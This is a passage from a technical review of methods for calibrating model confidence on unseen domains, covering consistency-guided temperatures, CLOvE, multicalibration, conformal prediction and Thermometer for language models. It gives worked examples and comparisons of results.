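The consistency-guided temperature improves most on the pooled temperature for sketches, by 11.8 points. It does worse than both the pooled temperature and no calibration on Photo, Caltech and MNIST, the three domains where the uncalibrated model had the lowest ECE. That ECE was below 2.4% on all three, and no lower than 6% on any of the other 13. Choi and colleagues attribute the Photo result to the network's pretraining on ImageNet, which consists of photographs, and say that calibration in general can do harm there. But the pooled temperature slightly improved Photo, so the harm comes from the size of the consistency-guided correction.

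On six domains the method even has a lower ECE than the oracle, which is possible because the oracle minimises NLL instead.

### Where the gain comes from

A simpler version of the method, which leaves the features unchanged and only penalises differences in confidence between two images of the same class, achieves most of the full method's gain over the pooled temperature. Choi and colleagues measured its average ECE at 5.25% on Office-Home and 6.96% on Digits-DG, where it achieved about nine-tenths of the gain. On PACS its ECE was 6.27%, and it achieved about three-fifths of the gain. The split into style and content therefore helps most on PACS, where the domains look most different. On that dataset, the style term alone gave 5.09% and the content term alone 5.47%, compared with 4.31% for both together.

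I suspect most of the benefit comes from using a higher temperature, however it is chosen. The temperature fitted on noisy images also does well on Office-Home and Digits-DG and badly on easy domains, with an ECE of 15.70% on Photo and 18.30% on Caltech. A useful control would be to multiply the pooled temperature by a constant chosen on held-out source domains.

The training set-up matters as well. Because the classifier had trained on the calibration domains, NLL probably gave little reason to lower confidence, and the consistency terms supply one. Choi and colleagues also ran PACS the way Gong and colleagues do, with one domain for training, two for calibration and one for testing. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 50.2%, and the advantage shrank:

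| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cluster | 10.36 | 25.75 | 6.97 | 10.52 | 13.40 |
| Predicted temperature | 14.80 | 20.11 | 8.27 | 12.10 | 13.82 |
| Consistency-guided temperature | 9.91 | 14.59 | 11.01 | 12.84 | 12.09 |

The consistency-guided temperature is now worse than both alternatives on photographs and sketches, and its lead in the average score comes mainly from cartoons. This comparison doesn't include a pooled temperature, so it doesn't show whether the consistency terms still help in this setting.

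### One temperature for two unseen domains

If the two domains of the running example are both unseen, any temperature between the ones they need gives a per-domain ECE of 0.10, the same as the pooled temperature. A different shared temperature can only move error from one domain to the other. The experiments don't test this case, because each unseen domain has its own classifier and temperature.

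Moving the error between domains can still be worthwhile. On all four datasets, the consistency-guided temperature lowered the highest per-domain ECE, for example from 14.21% to 8.59% on PACS and from 21.21% to 12.50% on Digits-DG. A hospital network that worries most about overconfidence at its worst site might accept some underconfidence at the others.

The alternative is to apply the signal to each input separately, which also fits the PACS finding better. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam et al., 2025) uses each prediction's consistency across style-altered versions of the image to estimate the chance that it is correct. The paper studies models that keep adapting to the test data after deployment, and reports a calibration error 13 percentage points lower on average than with conventional calibration methods.

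### Consistency in language models

The split into style and content is specific to images because it relies on averages over the positions of a convolutional grid. For text, a paraphrase is the obvious substitute for a style swap. The loss could be the NLL plus the divergence between the scaled prediction for a question and the unscaled prediction for its paraphrase. No published method appears to set a shared temperature this way.

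Content swaps are harder to carry over from images to multiple-choice questions, because two images in the class "dog" both show dogs, while two questions whose answer is B may have nothing else in common. Paraphrases vary the wording within a task, so they would poorly imitate a shift from school science to medicine.

Several studies use paraphrases for related purposes. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the most similar objective, but uses it to retrain the model. That objective combines a KL divergence between predictions for two paraphrases with a loss for accuracy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) samples answers to several paraphrases of each question and finds that this improves calibration without lowering accuracy. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) combines paraphrasing with calibrators fitted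 on some question-answering datasets and tested on others, and suggests that 5 to 10 paraphrases are enough.

Language models also show something like the PACS pattern. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds misleading hints to a prompt, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. Models were less accurate on questions where the hints changed their answers more often. The method reduces confidence on each of those questions individually, which lowered average ECE from 23% to 7% on seven classification benchmarks. It still needs labelled data from each task to fit the size of the reduction.

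The closest methods that do set one shared temperature compare two models instead of two versions of a question. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, start from the observation that a language model is usually better calibrated before its developers train it to follow instructions and human preferences. They choose the later model's temperature to match the earlier one's predictions on unlabelled questions:

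$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \sum_n D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_n^{\text{base}}\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z_n/T)\bigr)$$

Here $z_n$ are the later model's logits for question $n$, and $p_n^{\text{base}}$ is the earlier model's prediction. As in the image method, the temperature scales only one of the two distributions, but their order is reversed.

Disagreement again pushes the temperature up, and here no NLL term limits the increase. When the two models choose different answers, the earlier model may give the later model's answer a very low probability even if that answer is right. Luo, Wang and colleagues therefore fit only on questions where the models agree. With a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, this method reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.68% to 8.60%, compared with 9.75% for temperatures fitted on labels.

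*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements but gives them less weight when the later model's answer has less support from its earlier version and from other pretrained models. The paper also proves that the fitted temperature is finite if and only if the weighted mean of a particular difference, taken over all questions, is positive. For each question, this difference is the average of the later model's logits weighted by the earlier model's probabilities, minus the plain average of those logits.

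Across 12 models on medical questions, average ECE was 31.9% without calibration, 6.7% when the temperature was fitted only on agreements and 5.1% with the weights. Across seven models on mathematics questions, the averages were 26.4%, 7.8% and 5.7%, respectively. Both methods need unlabelled questions from the target task, so neither can set a temperature in advance for an unseen task.

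## Requiring calibration in every source domain

The methods so far correct a model's confidence without changing its answers. That is not enough if the model relies on a cue that predicts the answer in the source domains but not in a new one. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) argues that labelled data from several domains can expose such a cue. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of them are ill at one hospital but 95% at another. The features behind that 0.9 then predict illness differently at the two hospitals, and may do so differently again at a third. Wald and colleagues therefore propose choosing or training models to be calibrated in each source domain separately.

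### Coloured digits

The main illustration uses handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, coloured red or green. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and both labels are equally common. By design, shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour predicts it 90% of the time in one source domain, 80% in the other and only 10% in the new domain, where the link between colour and label is reversed.

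The table compares three predictors. The one that uses both cues is the best possible on merged data. Its confidence is 0.94 when colour and shape agree, and it follows colour with a confidence of 0.65 when they conflict.

| | Colour only | Colour and shape | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.85 | 0.94 or 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy in the two sources | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
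| Accuracy in the new domain | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| ECE on merged source data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE in each source | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| ECE in the new domain | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0 |

A temperature can't repair the colour predictor, because it never changes the answer, and with two options confidence can't fall below 0.5. Even an oracle temperature, which would grow without limit here, leaves a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.1, for an error of 0.40. Varying the temperature from image to image can't lower the error any further. Only reversing the answers would help, and the source data gives no reason to do that.

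A predictor that is calibrated in both sources can't use colour. There are four combinations of shape and colour, and a probability given to only one of them can't be right in both sources. When both cues point to a high digit, for example, the digit is high 96% of the time in one source and 92% in the other. Combinations must therefore share probabilities. Only two ways of sharing work in both sources. The predictor can group images by shape and give a probability of 0.75 to the label that the shape suggests, or it can give every image a probability of 0.5.

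A model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless, so training must require accuracy as well as calibration. However, accuracy on the source data alone favours models that rely on colour. When Wald and colleagues picked a trained network by its accuracy on held-out source data, it scored 85.4% in the source domains and 11.0% in the new one.

### Why calibration carries over to the new domain

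Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if inputs with the same output have the same label frequency in every source domain. A classifier that is calibrated in every source is invariant by definition. They also prove that if a classifier is invariant, one shared correction curve can calibrate it in every source without raising its squared error in any of them. Fitting a separate curve for each source tests for invariance. If the curves differ by more than noise, a shared curve can calibrate the classifier in every source only by mapping different outputs to the same value.

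Invariance in two domains says nothing in general about a third. It does here because the new domain's distribution is a weighted combination of the two source distributions:

$$p_{\text{new}} = -7\,p_{90} + 8\,p_{80}$$

The subscripts give the accuracy of colour in each source, and −7 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.8 = 0.1, as required. Because one weight is negative, the new domain is not a mixture of the sources, and it lies far outside their range. But calibration gaps combine with the same weights, so if they are all zero in both sources, they are all zero in the new domain. Wald and colleagues note that this holds for any linear combination of the source distributions.

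The same arithmetic explains why the colour predictor fails. It is underconfident by 0.05 in one source domain and overconfident by 0.05 in the other, so its overconfidence in the new domain is −7 × (−0.05) + 8 × 0.05 = 0.75.

Such large weights also make the guarantee fragile, because an error of 0.01 in each source could become 0.15 in the new domain. With 1,000 labelled digits from each source, the shape predictor's measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points in each, but the accuracy calculated from these measurements for the new domain has a standard error of about 15 points. Calibration that looks perfect in the sources is therefore weak evidence about a domain so far away.

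### The theorem and its conditions

Wald and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simple kind of data. Theorem 1 concerns a linear classifier $f(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$ with two labels, coded here as $y = \pm 1$, where $\sigma$ is any invertible function. Its conditions are:

- The label has the same frequency in every domain, and all features are effects of the label, as symptoms are effects of a disease.
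- Given the label, the stable features follow a normal distribution that is the same in every domain.
- Given the label, $d$ unstable features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, which vary with the domain $i$. They are independent of the stable features.
- There are more than $2d$ source domains, and they lie in general position: for every non-zero vector $u$, the vectors $(\Sigma_i u + \mu_i,\, 1)$ span $d+1$ dimensions. Almost every set of domains meets this condition.

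If the classifier is perfectly calibrated in all the source domains, its weights on the unstable features are zero. It is then calibrated in every domain of this kind, however extreme.

Given the label $y$, the score $s = w^\top x$ in domain $i$ is normal with mean $y\,m_i$ and variance $v_i$, so the log-odds of the label given the score are $2 m_i s / v_i$ plus a constant. Scores can correspond to the same label probabilities in every domain only if $m_i/v_i$ is the same everywhere. This holds if the unstable features have zero weight. Otherwise, each domain adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, and with more than $2d$ domains in general position there is no solution.

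With too few domains there can be one. Take a stable feature with mean $\pm 1$ and variance 1, and one unstable feature:

| Domain | Unstable feature: mean, variance | Sum of the two features: $m$, $v$ | $m/v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | ±1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Source 2 | ±3, 3 | 4, 4 | 1 |
| New | ∓1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0 |

A classifier that simply adds the two features can be perfectly calibrated in both sources. In the new domain its accuracy is 50%, while its average confidence is about 83%. A third source domain would normally have exposed the problem, as the theorem requires. (Two domains were enough for the coloured digits, but their cues are binary, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.)

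By this count, 20 hospitals can rule out at most nine unstable features. If the unstable features are uncorrelated and equally variable within each hospital, $d + 2$ domains suffice and the limit rises to 18. Both limits are small compared with the 512 entries in the feature vectors that Gong and colleagues clustered, although only some of those entries would be unstable. A second theorem covers linear regression where some features are causes of the outcome, and it also requires more domains as the number of features grows.

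The assumption about label frequency matters as well. If only 20% of the digits in a new domain are high, the shape predictor is right 43% of the time when it answers "high" and 92% when it answers "low". Its overall accuracy is still 75%, so ECE computed from confidence would be zero even though neither answer is calibrated. Wald and colleagues treat the theory as motivation for the method, because it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

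### A training penalty and two isotonic curves

To train a model for calibration in every source, Wald and colleagues add a penalty called CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments) to the usual loss. For a domain with $m$ labelled examples, let $\hat p_i$ be the model's confidence on example $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for that domain is

$$r = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - \hat p_i)(c_j - \hat p_j)\,k(\hat p_i, \hat p_j), \qquad k(p,q) = e^{-2.5(p-q)^2}$$

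The kernel $k$ gives most weight to pairs with similar confidence. If the model is consistently overconfident or underconfident around some confidence level, the products there are mostly positive and the penalty rises. Unlike ECE, the penalty needs no bins and changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can minimise it directly. The full objective sums the usual loss and $\lambda r$ over all source domains. For the colour predictor, the penalty is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ in each source domain, whereas the same formula on merged data gives zero.

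The post-hoc alternative is isotonic regression, which Yu and colleagues also tested. The "naive" version fits one curve to the merged data. The "robust" version minimises the squared error in whichever source domain is worst:

$$z^\star = \arg\min_z \max_e \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(f_{e,i}) - y_{e,i}\bigr)^2$$

Here $f_{e,i}$ is the model's output on example $i$ from domain $e$, and $y_{e,i}$ is 0 or 1. For the colour predictor, the naive curve leaves confidence at 0.85. The robust curve lowers it to 0.80, which is correct in the source domain where colour is less reliable, off by 0.10 in the other source domain, and off by 0.70 in the new domain. Neither curve can remove the effect of colour, because each takes only the model's output as input.

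A third option is to train many models and select among them. Wald and colleagues calibrate each candidate, discard those below a chosen source accuracy and take the one with the lowest average ECE across the source domains. Among 300 networks trained on coloured digits, this average correlated at −0.92 with accuracy in the new domain. With the accuracy threshold below 75%, the selected network scored 65.0% in the new domain, compared with 11.0% for the one selected by accuracy. The advantage quickly disappeared at higher thresholds. The dataset's designers know that 75% is the best a stable predictor can do, but a network of hospitals would have no such figure to help it choose a threshold.

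### Tests on unseen domains

Wald and colleagues also used four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. The table shows their results for models trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | What is new in the test data | Measure | Original model | Naive isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | One hospital | Accuracy, % | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
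| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years | Accuracy in worst region, % | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | No new domain | Average group accuracy, % | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | Five countries | Correlation with wealth | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.834 | – |

(The paper's results table calls the FMoW regions unseen, but its splits separate years, not regions.)

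The isotonic curves can change accuracy because, unlike a temperature, they can move the point at which a probability crosses 0.5. The gains from CLOvE look large, but these figures all measure accuracy or how well the model ranks places by wealth. None measures ECE on unseen domains, so the experiments don't show whether confidence there became better calibrated.

Only Camelyon17 and PovertyMap have domains that are new in the sense used here, and of these two, CLOvE was tested only on Camelyon17. That test has a single unseen hospital, and the original model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across training runs. CLOvE also retrained the top layers on 60,000 labelled patches that the original model hadn't trained on. The comparison doesn't include the same retraining without CLOvE's penalty, so some of the 9-point gain may come from the extra data.

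An independent test gave mixed results. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, applied the penalty to two regression tasks. When predicting personal incomes in unseen groups of occupations, the penalty lowered the typical error from 0.487 to 0.455. On PovertyMap, the correlation in the worse of urban and rural areas was 0.48 with ordinary training and 0.46 with the penalty. The latter rose to 0.51 when they chose the settings using data from countries in neither the training nor the test set. The standard errors on PovertyMap were between 0.06 and 0.09, so none of these differences is clear. Wu and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to $\lambda$, whose best value depends on a shift that is unknown in advance.

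*Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE* (Liu, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the simpler methods on synthetic data like that in the theorem. Each of the 200 datasets had four source domains, four unseen domains, four stable features and four unstable features. The naive isotonic curve raised average accuracy on the unseen domains by 3.2 points for logistic regression, 2.1 for a linear support vector machine, 1.5 for a neural network and 0.5 for AdaBoost. The changes for decision trees, random forests and naive Bayes were not statistically significant.

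These gains don't confirm the theorem, which would require more than eight source domains here, and they may not come from calibration. For logistic regression, the area under the ROC curve also rose by 0.038, although an isotonic curve can change the ranking of scores only by creating ties. The software function Liu used can also train several copies of the classifier and average them, which could explain part of the improvement. Like Wald and colleagues, Liu doesn't report calibration on unseen domains.

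The evidence is stronger for using source-domain calibration to select models. On each of three synthetic datasets, Liu trained 400 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Average ECE in the source domains correlated with accuracy on unseen domains at −0.84, −0.64 and −0.70. Accuracy on held-out source data was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.31. All three datasets had fewer source domains than the theorem requires, so source ECE can help in choosing a model even when the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

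### Calibration within overlapping groups

Source domains are only one way to divide the data. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap: scans of patients over 70, say, and scans from an older type of machine. Wu and colleagues write the condition with a function $h$ for each group:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(X)\,(Y - f(X)) \,\big|\, f(X) = v\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and } v$$

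For an ordinary group, $h(x)$ is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, but it can also be a weight that varies smoothly with $x$.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use this condition to carry predictions from one source population to many others. Under covariate shift, let $w(x)$ be the density ratio between the unseen population $U$ and the source data $S$, as in the bound for clusters. Among inputs with output $v$,

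$$\mathbb{E}_U[Y - f(X) \mid f(X) = v] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_S[w(X)\,(Y - f(X)) \mid f(X) = v]}{\mathbb{E}_S[w(X) \mid f(X) = v]}$$

If $w$ is one of the functions $h$ or a weighted sum of them, the numerator is zero and the predictor is calibrated in $U$. One fit therefore calibrates the predictor for every population whose $w$ has this form, without data from any of them. The usual alternative, propensity scoring, uses inputs from each new population to reweight the source data.

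If the three groups are all patients, patients over 70, and patients scanned on older machines, the guarantee covers a clinic with more patients over 70 or more scans from older machines. It doesn't cover a clinic where patients over 70 are especially likely to be scanned on older machines, unless patients over 70 scanned on older machines are also a group. It also doesn't cover kinds of scans that never occur in the source data.

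*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* calibrates a language model's confidence scores within groups, including clusters of prompts. By the same reasoning, these scores should remain calibrated if the mix of groups changes but the kinds of prompts within each group do not. They may still be miscalibrated on a new kind of question that falls into one of those groups.

Calibration within groups of inputs is not enough for the coloured digits. The predictor that uses both cues gives the true merged label frequency for each image, so it is perfectly calibrated on merged data within every possible group of images, such as red images or thin sevens. Yet its error in the new domain is 0.64. The guarantee for groups of inputs doesn't apply because this is not covariate shift. When both cues point to a high digit, the digit is high at least 92% of the time in the sources but only 25% in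 the new domain.

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to this case by letting $h$ depend on both the input and the label, so the density ratio for a source domain is a valid $h$. For the source where colour is 90% accurate, this ratio is 1.06 for images whose colour matches the label and 0.67 for the others. Wu and colleagues prove that a predictor is multicalibrated for all such source ratios exactly when it is invariant across the source domains. This extends the result of Wald and colleagues to predictors that are only approximately calibrated.

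Their bound for a domain $P$ whose ratio is among the functions $h$ is

$$R_P(f) \le \inf_g R_P(g \circ f) + 2\sqrt{\alpha}$$

where $R_P$ is the mean squared error and $\alpha$ limits the squared multicalibration error. No correction $g$ of the output could then lower the error in $P$ by more than $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. The bound is loose. With calibration errors of 0.05, as for the colour predictor in its source domains, it allows a possible improvement of 0.10, but the best correction in either source would gain only 0.0025.

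Allowing $h$ to depend on the label can make the condition impossible to satisfy. When $h$ depends only on the input, the true label frequencies always satisfy it, but when $h$ is the label itself, only a predictor that is always right does. Estimating the ratio for a new domain also requires labels from that domain. In practice the functions come from the source domains, so the guarantee covers combinations of those domains, and a new domain may not be such a combination.

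### Unknown mixtures of known domains

A less ambitious guarantee covers only mixtures, where all the weights are positive and sum to one. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) provides such a guarantee for conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of a confidence. Conformal prediction scores each possible answer, with higher scores for less plausible ones, and keeps every answer that scores below a threshold. It uses labelled data to choose the threshold so that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 95% of the time.

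One threshold for merged data has the same weakness as a pooled temperature. If it covers 99% of cases in an easy domain and 91% in a hard one, coverage is 95% when the two are equally common but 91.8% when nine cases in ten are hard. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second classifier to estimate the probability $\hat\lambda_k(x)$ that an input comes from each domain $k$, and choose the smallest threshold $q$ for which

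$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\lambda_k(x)\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k + 1} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, 0.05 in this example, and $m_k(q)$ is how many of the $n_k$ labelled examples from domain $k$ have a correct answer that scores at most $q$. They prove that coverage holds for every mixture of the known domains if the domain classifier is multicalibrated over those mixtures. A variant that averages the domain probabilities over the whole test set requires those probabilities to be right only on average. In their image experiments, they calibrated the domain classifier with the multi-domain temperature scaling of Yu and colleagues.

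Their test on language uses a different method without such a proof. It needs no domain labels and gives more weight to labelled questions whose embeddings resemble the new question's. The method flags wrong answers by Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K. Across 100 random mixtures of the two datasets, it kept the share of wrong answers flagged closer to the target than a single threshold did.

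Every test question still came from one of the two datasets that supplied the labelled examples, so the result covers only new mixtures of those datasets. A new domain can fall well outside any such mixture. With the coloured digits, colour predicts the label with at least 80% accuracy in any mixture of the two source domains, but with only 10% accuracy in the new one.

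## Predicting one temperature for an unseen language-model task

A guarantee that covers mixtures does not help when users bring a language model a task unlike any in the labelled data. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) addresses this case by training a small network on labelled questions from many tasks. Given unlabelled questions from a new task, the network predicts the temperature for that task. Like the image method of Yu and colleagues, it predicts from the model's features, but it gives every question in a task the same temperature.

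### From hidden features to a temperature

The last layer of a language model turns a prompt $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, and each token's logit is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. For Llama-2-Chat 7B, the vector has 4,096 entries. Thermometer passes this vector through three branches. Each branch applies a linear layer with 512 outputs, sets the negative values to zero and combines the results into one number. A final linear layer combines the three numbers into a single value $u$, and the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^u)$, makes the result positive, which rules out the negative temperatures that a linear regression can produce.

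The whole network has about 6.3 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the language model's, and makes it only about 0.5% slower.

Write $\psi(x)$ for the network's output on one prompt. The temperature for task $k$ is the average over its $N_k$ prompts:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{n=1}^{N_k} \psi(x_n)$$

The language model stays frozen during training. At each step, Shen and colleagues pick a task at random, take 128 of its labelled questions, average the network's outputs and compute the NLL at that temperature. They then adjust the network to lower the total

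$$-\sum_{k}\Bigl[\,\sum_{n=1}^{N_k}\log p(y_n \mid x_n, T_k) \;+\; \lambda \log p_0(T_k)\Bigr]$$

The second term is a regulariser that discourages extreme temperatures. Here $p_0$ is a Gamma distribution with shape 1.25 and scale 4, and its negative logarithm, apart from a constant, is $(T - \ln T)/4$. This is lowest at $T = 1$. It is only 0.08 higher at $T = 2$ and 0.60 higher at $T = 5$, but it grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. (One of the paper's equations has the opposite sign for this term, which would reward extreme temperatures. The derivation before it and the training algorithm after it both have the sign given here.)

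A light penalty worked best. On MMLU, ECE was 10.1% with $\lambda = 1$, 7.8% with 0.01 and 7.6% with 0.001. With no penalty, training became numerically unstable and calibration was poor.

Thermometer's training minimizes negative log-likelihood (NLL), so it can penalize temperature errors of the same size differently, whereas the least-squares regression of Yu and colleagues penalizes them equally.

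The loss depends on a batch's outputs only through their average, so the network can't learn from the labels that one question needs a higher temperature than another in the same batch. It learns mainly from differences between tasks, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of questions. This is consistent with the experiments on MMLU, where ECE fell sharply when Shen and colleagues went from five training tasks to ten, and more slowly as they added the rest.

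### Why an average

Shen and colleagues derive the average from a probabilistic model. Each prompt contributes a normal distribution over the task's temperature, centred at $\psi(x)$ with variance 0.01. Multiplying $N$ of these gives a normal distribution centred on the average of the $\psi(x)$ values, with variance $0.01/N$. For the 1,533 questions on professional law, the standard deviation of this distribution is 0.0026.

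That precision is no evidence that the temperature is right, because the variance shrinks at the same rate even if every output is too high by the same amount. This is the kind of error to expect on an unfamiliar task.

Averaging also introduces error when a task contains different kinds of question. In the running example, domain A needs a temperature of 1 and domain B needs 2.59. Suppose a new task draws half its questions from each domain, and the network predicts the right temperature for every question. Averaging then gives every question a temperature of 1.80 and a confidence of 0.77, which is 0.13 too low for the A questions and 0.07 too high for the B questions. The average error is 0.10, the same as with the pooled temperature.

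On MMLU, averaging the predicted temperatures gave slightly but consistently lower ECE than using a separate temperature for each question. The questions within a subject are probably similar enough that averaging removes more noise than information. Training also does little to make each question's temperature accurate on its own.

### How many unlabelled questions it takes

The average over a few questions may differ from the average $\bar\psi$ over all the questions that a task could produce. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and $C$ and have variance $V$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 2/N^2$,

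$$\Bigl|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(x_n) - \bar\psi\Bigr| \;\le\; \frac{4C}{3}\,\frac{\ln N}{N} + 2\sqrt{\frac{V \ln N}{N}}$$

(The published lemma has $\sqrt{2V}$ in place of $2\sqrt{V}$, because its proof starts from a version of Bernstein's inequality that lacks a factor of 2.) If ECE changes by at most $L$ per unit of temperature, $L$ times the right-hand side bounds the effect on ECE.

When two options have logits that differ by 2.197, confidence changes by at most 0.20 per unit of temperature, so $L = 0.2$. If the outputs lie between 0 and 4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound on the change in ECE is 5.6 points with 128 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000. Both figures are pessimistic, since the standard error of the average with 128 questions is 0.018, which corresponds to about 0.4 points of ECE.

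In practice far fewer questions were enough. Shen and colleagues estimated temperatures for MMLU subjects from 1, 16 or 128 unlabelled questions and measured ECEs of 8.1%, 7.4% and 7.8% respectively. The differences are within the noise. A company could set a temperature from the first few support tickets it receives, if those tickets are typical of the rest.

If the network's average for the task is wrong, more questions won't correct it. The lemma bounds only the distance to $\bar\psi$, which may be far from the right temperature for the task.

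### Turning free text into a yes-or-no question

Thermometer needs an answer that is a single token, such as the letter of an option. For free-form answers, Shen and colleagues add a second question:

1. The model answers the original question in as few words as possible.
2. A new prompt repeats the passage, the question and the model's answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, with A for yes and B for no.
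3. For training and testing, the right letter is A if the answer shares at least one word with the reference answer, and B otherwise.

The temperature then divides the logits for A and B as in any multiple-choice question.

Confidence here means the model's confidence in its "yes" or "no" verdict on whether its original answer is right. If it outputs "no" with a confidence of 0.8, the original answer has an implied 0.2 chance of being right. A temperature can move that chance towards 0.5 but can't change a "no" to a "yes". On six reading-comprehension datasets, the verdicts of Llama-2-Chat 7B were right between 70.5% and 88.7% of the time.

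The marking rule is lenient, because one shared word is enough for an answer to count as correct, even if it is otherwise wrong. Thermometer learns to match this rule, so its confidences may be poorly calibrated against a stricter judge.

### Results on held-out tasks

Shen and colleagues tested two models, Llama-2-Chat 7B and FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2022. They used three benchmarks:

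- MMLU has 57 subjects with four-option questions. Shen and colleagues trained on 56 subjects and tested on the remaining one, for each subject in turn.
- From BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 varied tasks, they took 23 multiple-choice tasks with at least 1,000 training questions and again held out one at a time.
- MRQA supplies reading-comprehension questions with free-form answers. They trained on six of its datasets and tested on six others.

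The pooled temperature is fitted on the same tasks used to train Thermometer. The table gives average per-task ECE in per cent. The last column gives the share of the ECE gap between the pooled and oracle temperatures that Thermometer closes, calculated from the published averages.

| Benchmark | Model | No calibration | Pooled temperature | Thermometer | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
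| MMLU | Llama-2-Chat 7B | 26.0 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 72% |
| MMLU | FLAN-T5-XL | 18.1 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 43% |
| BIG-bench | Llama-2-Chat 7B | 23.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 4.4 | −7% |
| BIG-bench | FLAN-T5-XL | 19.2 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 55% |
| MRQA | Llama-2-Chat 7B | 12.7 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 14% |

In every row, most of the improvement over no calibration comes from the pooled temperature alone. Thermometer clearly improves on it for Llama on MMLU and for FLAN-T5 on BIG-bench, where its ECE was lower on 20 of the 23 tasks. For FLAN-T5 on MMLU, the gain is 1.3 points, barely larger than its margin of error. The other two rows show no reliable difference. On MRQA, Thermometer did better on four datasets and worse on two.

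Part of the ECE on MMLU is sampling noise. With ten bins and 250 test questions, about the average for an MMLU subject, this noise alone could contribute up to 6.6 points, so much of the oracle's 6.2% may not be real miscalibration. NLL doesn't use bins, and measured by NLL, Thermometer closes 69% of the gap for Llama on MMLU, almost the same share as with ECE.

Llama-2 was better calibrated with Thermometer than without it on all 57 MMLU subjects, whereas the image calibrators often made calibration worse on easy domains. But the uncalibrated Llama-2 model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 26 points on average, so even a rough correction would help almost everywhere. A model that is already well calibrated on some tasks would be a harder test.

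Other methods that need no labels did worse than Thermometer on MMLU. Averaging Llama's predictions over reordered options gave an ECE of 19.6%. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 31.5%, which was worse than leaving the model uncalibrated. On MRQA, however, the reordering method reached 6.7%, about the same as Thermometer.

Replacing the network with a linear function raised Llama's ECE on MMLU from 7.8% to 10.2%, still better than the pooled temperature. Depth made little difference, with an ECE of 7.9% for a version with no hidden layer and 7.5% for a deeper one. Shen and colleagues say that Thermometer outperforms linear counterparts, but the linear version has the same training objective as Thermometer, so the comparison doesn't directly test Yu and colleagues' two-step regression.

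Shen and colleagues also found that, on MMLU, a temperature fitted on questions from the test subject outperformed Thermometer once about 30 labelled questions were available. This is plausible under the standard-error formula for a constant logit gap, which gives an uncertainty of 9 percentage points in the fitted confidence with 30 labels at 50% accuracy. Labelling 30 questions takes little work if someone can mark the answers, which limits Thermometer's value for a single known task.

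### How new the held-out tasks are

Holding out an MMLU subject is a mild test because all 57 subjects have four options and the same prompt, and many are closely related. Training a network on high-school biology, for example, prepares it well for college biology. The subjects differ in topic and difficulty, but a language model's features probably carry information about both.

BIG-bench is more varied. Its tasks range from arithmetic to social reasoning and recognising digits drawn with keyboard characters, and the number of answer options varies by task. But some of the 23 tasks closely resemble each other. One is to decide whether two lines of film dialogue come from the same speaker, and another is to do the same for plays. Two others both involve checking facts. MRQA separates training and test data most strictly, since the test datasets have different sources and question styles,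 but all of them are reading comprehension with the same yes-or-no format.

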